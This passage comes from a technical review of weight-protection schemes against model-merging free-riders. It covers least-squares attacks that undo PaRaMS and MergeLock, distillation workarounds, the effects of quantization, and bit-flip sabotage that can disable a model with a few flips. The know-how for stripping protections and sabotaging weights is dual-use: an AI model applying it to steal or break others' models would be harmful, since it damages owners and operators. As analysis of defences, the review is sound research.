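Wei and colleagues tested PaRaMS against a well-informed free-rider who searches for the neuron order and scale factors that bring the protected weights closest to the base model's. In a merge of seven image classifiers, PaRaMS had cut accuracy from 84.1% to 7.1%, and the search brought it back to 80.3%. Setting a random 10% of the protected model's weights to zero reduced the recovered accuracy to 64.4%, but also lowered the model's own accuracy from 97.5% to 96.3%.

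Wang and colleagues also undid PaRaMS and recovered almost all the lost accuracy. They describe undoing only the shuffle, which suggests that rescaling the attention heads had contributed little to the protection. MergeLock seemed much stronger. For the scene classifier, realigning the weights before merging raised accuracy only from 3.8% to 5.4%, and they concluded that recovery was infeasible without data or a lot of computation. But their realignment allowed only rotations, which can't fully undo MergeLock's secret matrices because those matrices are not rotations.

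In June 2026, Guo and colleagues removed that restriction. Let the secret matrix be P, and write the protected weights as

$$W_{\text{protected}} = (W_{\text{base}} + \tau)P = W_{\text{base}}P + \tau P.$$

Fine-tuning changes the weights so little that the second term is typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the first. The protected weights are therefore almost exactly the public base weights multiplied by P. The thief knows the base weights, so they can estimate the matrix T that undoes P by ordinary least squares:

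$$\min_T \|W_{\text{protected}}\,T - W_{\text{base}}\|^2.$$

Suppose part of the base model is the column of weights (3, 4), and fine-tuning changes it to (3.04, 3.97). The owner multiplies both numbers by a secret factor of 7 and releases (21.28, 27.79). The thief looks for the factor that brings the released column closest to (3, 4) and finds 0.142843, which is close to the exact inverse, 1/7 (0.142857). Multiplying the released column by 0.142843 gives (3.0397, 3.9696), so the thief has recovered about 99% of the fine-tuning without knowing the secret factor.

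For shuffled neurons, the attack compares every neuron in the protected model with every neuron in the base model and finds the best overall matching. It needs no training data and no knowledge of which defence the owner used. Guo and colleagues applied it to every model in a merge without harming the unprotected ones.

They merged eight ViT-B/32 classifiers by task arithmetic, protecting a different one each time. The table gives the average accuracy on the protected model's task, which was 67.2% without protection.

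| Protection | Merged | Merged after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| PaRaMS | 5.5% | 66.4% |
| PaRaMS with some weights set to zero | 5.5% | 65.0% |
| MergeLock | 5.1% | 66.4% |
| PaRaMS and MergeLock together | 4.7% | 66.4% |
| MergeBarrier | 29.3% | 60.8% |
| MergeGuard | 34.0% | 50.6% |

MergeBarrier resisted the attack slightly better because it changes the feed-forward networks in a way the attack can't undo. The thief has to use the base model's feed-forward networks instead, and loses whatever the owner's fine-tuning had added there. The attack also worked on Qwen2-7B, a language model with seven billion weights. MergeLock had reduced the model's average score on three tasks from 49.1% to 2.3%, and the attack restored it to 49.0%.

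Guo and colleagues also prove that the error in the recovered attention weights is no larger than the task vector. This guarantee is weak, because the base model's weights already differ from the fine-tuned weights by exactly that much. The fit can't separate the secret matrix from any part of the fine-tuning that multiplying by another matrix could have produced. If fine-tuning had changed (3, 4) to (3.03, 4.04), the thief would get back (3, 4) and lose all of the fine-tuning. The same would happen with any square, invertible weight matrix.

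A single attention head has tall, narrow matrices, 768 by 64 in ViT-B/32, so fitting one head at a time loses much less. If the fine-tuning had no preferred direction, the loss would be about a twelfth of the task vector's squared size. The experiments are better evidence than the theorem for the claim that most of the fine-tuning survives. After the attack, models that PaRaMS or MergeLock had protected still averaged 88.8% when used alone, the same as the originals.

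An owner can't easily avoid this attack by hiding the base model. A free-rider needs the base model or a close relative to merge anything, and either would probably serve as the reference.

### Pushing the weights further from the base

Guo and colleagues propose a repair called anchor-repulsive fine-tuning, which makes the task vector larger. While the model learns its task, an extra penalty pushes each attention matrix W away from its base value until the distance reaches a fraction ρ of the base matrix's size:

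$$L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\sum_W \max\big(0,\;\rho\|W_{\text{base}}\| - \|W - W_{\text{base}}\|\big).$$

The published formula has min instead of max, so it would start pushing only after the matrix had passed the target distance, and would then never stop pushing. The paper's explanation describes the version above. Guo and colleagues set ρ to 5%, and after training they insert secret invertible matrices, as MergeLock does.

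The repaired models averaged 88.1% accuracy before merging, compared with 88.8% for ordinary fine-tuning. Merging reduced accuracy on the protected task to 4.6%, and the attack raised it to only 27.4%. On ViT-L/14, accuracy after the attack was 29.3%, compared with 84.6% for merging without the protection.

The repair may not work for the reason Guo and colleagues give. At 5%, the base weights are still 20 times larger than the task vector, so the thief should be able to estimate the secret matrix fairly well. Raising ρ from 2% to 8% lowered the accuracy after the attack only from 28.8% to 26.4%. Perhaps a model this far from its base no longer merges well, even with no secret matrix. Guo and colleagues don't report merging the repaired model before inserting the matrices, which would have checked this. They also tried only their original attack, and no one has reported trying an attack designed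 to get around the repair.

### Attacks on TRAP²

Guo and colleagues did not test or cite TRAP². Their attack would probably do almost nothing to a TRAP² model, because the protection is learned as part of the update and there is no secret matrix to recover.

Jang and colleagues ran their own tests of TRAP² against free-riders who had some data from each task. One method, ProDistill, used 64 examples per task to learn a separate merging strength for every weight. Merges that included a TRAP² adapter averaged 49.2%, against 73.8% without protection. Scores varied widely depending on which adapter was protected. The merged model scored 20.4% with the traffic-sign adapter protected but 70.7% with the texture adapter protected, so in the second case the protection had almost failed. Fine-tuning the merged model on the same small amount of data gave 45.5%, against 56.9% without protection.

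In these tests the free-rider always merged first and repaired the result afterwards. A more obvious plan is to retrain the TRAP² adapter alone before merging, so that it also works at half strength. Jang and colleagues do not report trying this, though a free-rider with a little data might find it easier than repairing a merged model.

As with MimosaNet, distillation should get around all of these designs. Wei and colleagues used a protected classifier to label new images, then fine-tuned the public base model on those labels. The resulting model merged normally, scoring 82.3% against 84.1% for an unprotected model. They argue that few free-riders would do this, since it costs more than fine-tuning a new model. But it needs only unlabelled images, so it could still appeal to someone whose main expense is labels.

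## What fragility costs honest users

The most common edit that both honest users and thieves make is changing the weights' number format, which is so routine that many people wouldn't call it an edit.

### Number formats

A computer stores each weight to a limited number of binary digits and rounds off the rest. *Half Precision Arithmetic fp16 Versus bfloat16* (Higham, 2018) lists the largest relative rounding error in three common formats. The last column compares each error with 10⁻⁷, the relative noise at which MimosaNet's networks began to lose accuracy.

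| Format | Bits per weight | Largest rounding error | Compared with 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| float32 | 32 | 6 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.6 times |
| float16 | 16 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | about 5,000 times |
| bfloat16 | 16 | 4 × 10⁻³ | about 40,000 times |

So a MimosaNet only just fits into float32. In either 16-bit format it would almost certainly fail, unless its cancelling weights happened to round to values that still cancel. Language models often use 16 bits from the start. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (Watts, Li and colleagues, 2026), for example, treats bfloat16 as its models' full precision.

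The lopsided split of 3·relu(2x + 1) has outgoing weights of 3,000 and −996. Bfloat16 can't store 3,000. The nearest values are 2,992 and 3,008, and 3,000 rounds to 3,008 under the usual rule for ties. This changes the output at x = 1 from 9 to 15. Float16 stores both weights exactly, so the output stays at 9.

A designer could avoid this by choosing only weights that the format can store exactly. But the computer also rounds the results of its calculations, so a small answer can be lost when huge terms cancel. Bfloat16 keeps about three decimal digits, as Higham notes in *What Is Bfloat16 Arithmetic* (2020), and near 100,000 its values are 512 apart. At x = 1, the network with the cancelling pair adds 9, 100,000 and −100,000. If the computer adds them in that order and keeps the running total in bfloat16, it loses the 9 at the first step and outputs 0, whereas adding the two large numbers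 first gives 9. Float16's largest finite number is about 65,500, so 100,000 overflows to infinity, and infinity minus infinity is undefined.

Some chips avoid most of this rounding error by keeping the running total in float32, where values near 100,000 are less than 0.01 apart. The format still limits how fragile a model can be. A MimosaNet's cancelling terms are around ten million times larger than the differences that decide its answer, and float32 values near ten million are 1 apart. If the terms were much larger, rounding would start to make the network's answers wrong. A model that rounds every result to bfloat16 probably can't be sensitive to relative noise much below 0.4%, because its own rounding would break it. Exact copies are an exception because they round in the same way.

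SpecDef has the same problem. In the earlier 2×2 example, the stretched matrix has entries of 5,000.5 and 4,999.5. Bfloat16 rounds all four entries to 4,992 and the compensating matrix's entries to 0.5 and −0.5. The two layers together then output zero for every input, as they also do in float16.

Rosati and colleagues tried quantization and simple rescaling as attacks to remove SpecDef, but left out the results because both "immediately destroy numerical stability". An honest user who quantizes the model would break it too. This is hard to reconcile with the 1.63 gigabytes of memory they report for a fully protected model of 876 million weights, or 16 bits per weight. Perhaps they kept the stretched matrices at a higher precision, or calculated the memory without measuring it.

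### Compression

People quantize language models to save memory and time. Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) explain in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* that most of the delay when a model writes text comes from moving its weights from memory to the processor, so storing the weights in fewer bits often makes it faster. Common methods use as few as 3 or 4 bits per weight.

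A simple quantization method stores each weight as a small whole number times a scale shared by many weights, so the largest weight determines the step size. In the network with the cancelling pair, the incoming weights are 2, 1,000 and 1,000. With 8 bits, the step size is 1,000/127, or about 7.9, so the weight of 2 rounds to zero. The two large copies still cancel, but the real neuron no longer responds to x, so the network gives the same output for every input. Quantization can therefore ruin a fragile model even when it preserves the cancellation. Methods that handle unusually large weights separately might avoid this.

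### Fine-tuning, repairs and running costs

SpecDef blocks training on harmless data as well as harmful data. An owner could give paying customers a way around such a restriction, as private mask pre-training does with its secret mask, but would then have to manage the secret and trust the people who hold it.

Users also make smaller repairs, such as editing a few weights to correct a fact or remove something the model should not have learned. Szentannai and colleagues' design leaves such repairs to the owner, who has to correct the original network, protect it again and send out a new copy. If the owner goes out of business, nobody can fix the model without first removing the protection. SpecDef is less restrictive, at least when the owner stretches only five matrices, because a repair confined to other layers should work normally.

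Developers also average the weights of related models to get a better one. The released version of SmolLM3, a language model with three billion weights, is 90% one version and 10% another. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found that quantization degraded this mixture less than either version alone. A user couldn't safely make such a mixture from a fragile model.

The extra resources needed to run the model depend on how much of it the owner protects. The largest MimosaNet had 56 neurons in each hidden layer instead of 32, and therefore about 85% more weights. The smallest had only about 10% more weights and was already fragile. With SpecDef, stretching a handful of matrices adds little, but stretching every eligible layer took one model from 360 million weights to 876 million, or 2.4 times as many.

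The user also loses the savings from compression. At 4 bits per weight, the ordinary 360-million-weight model would take about 0.18 gigabytes. If the protected version has to stay in float32, it needs about 3.5 gigabytes, over 19 times as much. TRAP², by contrast, requires more resources to train the model but not to run it.

### Faults and sabotage

The memory that stores a network's weights sometimes changes by itself, and an attacker can change it deliberately. Ordinary networks tolerate random errors much better than carefully aimed ones. Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2026) tested this in *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* by flipping sign bits, which switches a weight between positive and negative. Across 48 image classifiers, even 100,000 random flips often did little harm. But two well-chosen flips removed 99.8% of the accuracy of the image network ResNet-50, and two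 flips in the language model Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking reduced its accuracy from 78% to 0%.

The attacker needs no data and doesn't have to run the model. The attacker looks mainly for large weights, and in image networks for weights in the early layers, where an error affects every later layer.

Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*, found another small set of critical weights. They score each weight by multiplying it by the slope of the loss, with a minus sign in front:

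$$-\theta_i\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \theta_i}.$$

A weight's score approximates the effect of changing that weight by a small fraction of its size. Zeroing about 1,500 weights with extreme scores in a model with three billion weights reduced performance on most of the tests to almost nothing.

A cancelling pair makes the same product much larger. If we use the output instead of the loss and ignore signs, the original neuron's outgoing weight scores 3 × 3 = 9 at x = 1, while each outgoing weight in the pair scores 50 × 2,000 = 100,000.

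A fragile model should therefore be easier to disable for anyone who can write to its memory. In float32, flipping any one of 24 of the 32 bits in the pair's weight of −50 would move the output by at least 1, compared with only 11 bits in the original neuron's weight of 3. Galil and colleagues' attacker has to find the critical weights, but in a fragile model a random flip has a good chance of hitting one.

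Fragility helps a saboteur most when they can't control which weights change. Someone who can overwrite the whole model can destroy an ordinary one just as easily. But an attack called Rowhammer, which repeatedly reads one row of memory until bits in neighbouring rows flip, typically produces only scattered errors. These might be enough to break a fragile model, and so might a hardware fault with no attacker involved. All this is a prediction from the arithmetic. The main experiments on MimosaNet and SpecDef do not include bit flips, so they do not measure how much easier sabotage becomes.

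Fragility could help against subtler sabotage, where the attacker wants the model to keep working but make one particular mistake. *LEAN* (Rahaman and Bhunia, 2026) tests an attack that flips up to 30 bits to make a classifier confuse one class with another. The attack succeeded 95% of the time on an ordinary ResNet-18 and left accuracy on the other classes almost unchanged. The same flips would probably break a fragile model completely, and its operator would be much more likely to notice.

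### Training for the opposite property

LEAN itself is a way of training networks to be less sensitive to bit flips. Rahaman and Bhunia estimate the damage from flipping the sign bit of weight i as

$$d_i = \left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i}\right|\Delta,$$

where Δ is the amount by which the flip changes the weight. With 8-bit storage, this amount is the same for every weight in a layer and depends on the layer's largest weight. In an ordinary ResNet-18, the most sensitive 1% of weights account for about a fifth of the total damage.

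LEAN adds two penalties to the loss. The first shrinks unusually large weights, which reduces Δ for the whole layer. The second lowers the slopes of the 1% of weights with the highest estimated damage. MimosaNet does nearly the opposite, adding large weights and making the output depend on them.

After ten epochs of this training, nine image classifiers had between 5 and 13 times fewer highly sensitive weights, and none lost more than half a percentage point of accuracy. Rahaman and Bhunia also checked the estimates by flipping bits in one ResNet-18. The 100 most damaging flips they found raised the loss by an average of 0.009 each, down from 0.031. The second penalty alone lowered the slopes without reducing this damage, so the improvement comes largely from removing outliers.

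They then attacked the network with a search that repeatedly tries the most promising bits and keeps the most harmful flip. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10. In the last three columns, an error-correcting code, which detects and repairs flipped bits, protects the most sensitive 1% of weights.

| Training | 10 flips, no code | 50 flips, no code | 200 flips, code | 300 flips, code | 500 flips, code |
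|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 41% | 10% | 26% | 17% | 10% |
| LEAN | 81% | 10% | 95% | 95% | 94% |

LEAN alone only delays the collapse. With the error-correcting code, it withstood 300 flips in all three training runs and 500 in two of them, but Rahaman and Bhunia did not simulate the code. They assumed that it would repair every flip to a weight it covered.

A code that covers 1% of the weights would do little for a fragile model, because many more of its weights are sensitive. Its operator would probably have to cover all of them, which Rahaman and Bhunia estimate takes 12% to 20% of the model's memory.

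Removing outliers can also help with compression. LEAN training improved two of three small language models at 4 bits per weight. At 4 bits, the perplexity of Llama-3.2-1B fell from 21.4 to 18.9, but at full precision it rose from 11.5 to 12.1.

### Fragility that nobody planned

Some sensitivity to weight changes comes from ordinary training. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) studied pre-training, the long first stage in which a language model learns from general text. They trained small models on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens, then added random noise to the weights. The same amount of noise did more damage to models trained on more tokens.

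At first this hardly matters, because the model improves faster than its sensitivity grows. Beyond some point the added sensitivity outweighs the improvement, and more pre-training makes the noisy model worse even though the original keeps getting better. Springer and colleagues found the same pattern with fine-tuning. OLMo-1B, a public model with a billion weights, did up to 3% worse on a test of following instructions when they fine-tuned it after 3 trillion tokens of pre-training than after 2.3 trillion. They did not see this in a version with seven billion weights, at least up to 3 trillion tokens.

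They explain the turning point with a two-layer linear network that learns the features of its data one at a time, strongest first. Learning a feature of strength σ lowers the error by σ². But it also gives the noise another way to do harm, so the expected error after noise changes by at least

$$(2d\gamma^2 - \sigma)\,\sigma,$$

where d is the number of inputs and γ the size of the noise. With 100 inputs and noise of 0.05, 2dγ² is 0.5. Learning any feature weaker than 0.5 then makes the noisy network worse.

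Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues attribute more of the harm from quantization to the learning rate, which developers usually lower towards the end of pre-training. They measured this harm at different stages of SmolLM3's training. After an early rise, it stayed roughly constant for around 10 trillion tokens while the learning rate was constant, then rose sharply when the rate fell. They also trained a small model on different numbers of tokens, up to 100 billion, and the harm was about the same each time once they had lowered the rate.

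The likely mechanism is the stability limit that also governs the cancelling pair. A high learning rate keeps the model out of sharply curved regions, which it can enter at a lower rate. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, argue that this explains why long pre-training makes fine-tuning more harmful.

That may not be the whole explanation. Every model in Springer and colleagues' controlled experiments finished with a learning rate of zero, so differences in the final rate can't account for the trend. The effect also depends on the kind of model. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) reports that longer pre-training made small vision models more stable during fine-tuning but could make language models less stable.

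Whatever the cause, this fragility is mild compared with MimosaNet's, since a model that loses a few percentage points after fine-tuning is still worth stealing. But because of it, many developers are trying to reduce the sensitivity that fragile designs increase. Watts and colleagues use sharpness-aware minimization. At each step, this method moves the weights a short way in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights. The model therefore learns to do well even when its weights are changed slightly.

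This roughly doubles the computation in each step, so for a billion-weight model, Watts and colleagues used it only for the last 50 billion tokens, after 4 trillion tokens of ordinary training. Their model lost 31% less of its general ability than one that finished training in the usual way when they fine-tuned it on mathematics, and 40% less when they quantized it to 4 bits. An owner who wants customers to adapt and compress a model would choose this kind of training over a fragile design.

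### Sensitivity to inputs

Fragility is sensitivity to changes in a network's weights, and a network can have it without being sensitive to changes in its inputs. Somebody can exploit sensitivity to inputs by making an adversarial input, which is an input altered slightly, often too little for a person to notice, so that the network gives a wrong answer.

Raising x from 1 to 1.1 raises the output from 9 to 9.6 in all three versions of the example neuron, even though they differ enormously in their sensitivity to the weights. The cancelling copies have slopes of +50,000 and −50,000 with respect to the input, which add up to zero and leave the original slope of 6.

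The same holds for any function-preserving change. If two networks give the same output for every input, an adversarial input that fools one also fools the other. MimosaNet and SpecDef should therefore make a model neither easier nor harder to fool, apart from rounding errors. The main experiments on these two methods don't test adversarial inputs, so this conclusion is based only on the algebra.

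Rounding could make the network look harder to fool than it is. Attackers usually find adversarial inputs by following the slope of the output with respect to the input. Near 50,000, bfloat16 values are 256 apart, so computing in that format could turn the slope of 6 into zero. An attacker who merged the cancelling neurons, or who searched by trying inputs without using slopes, would still find the same weaknesses.

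The argument doesn't cover SOPHON, private mask pre-training or TRAP², because their training changes the function as well as the weights. A model trained this way could be easier or harder to fool than an ordinary one, so its owner would have to test it.
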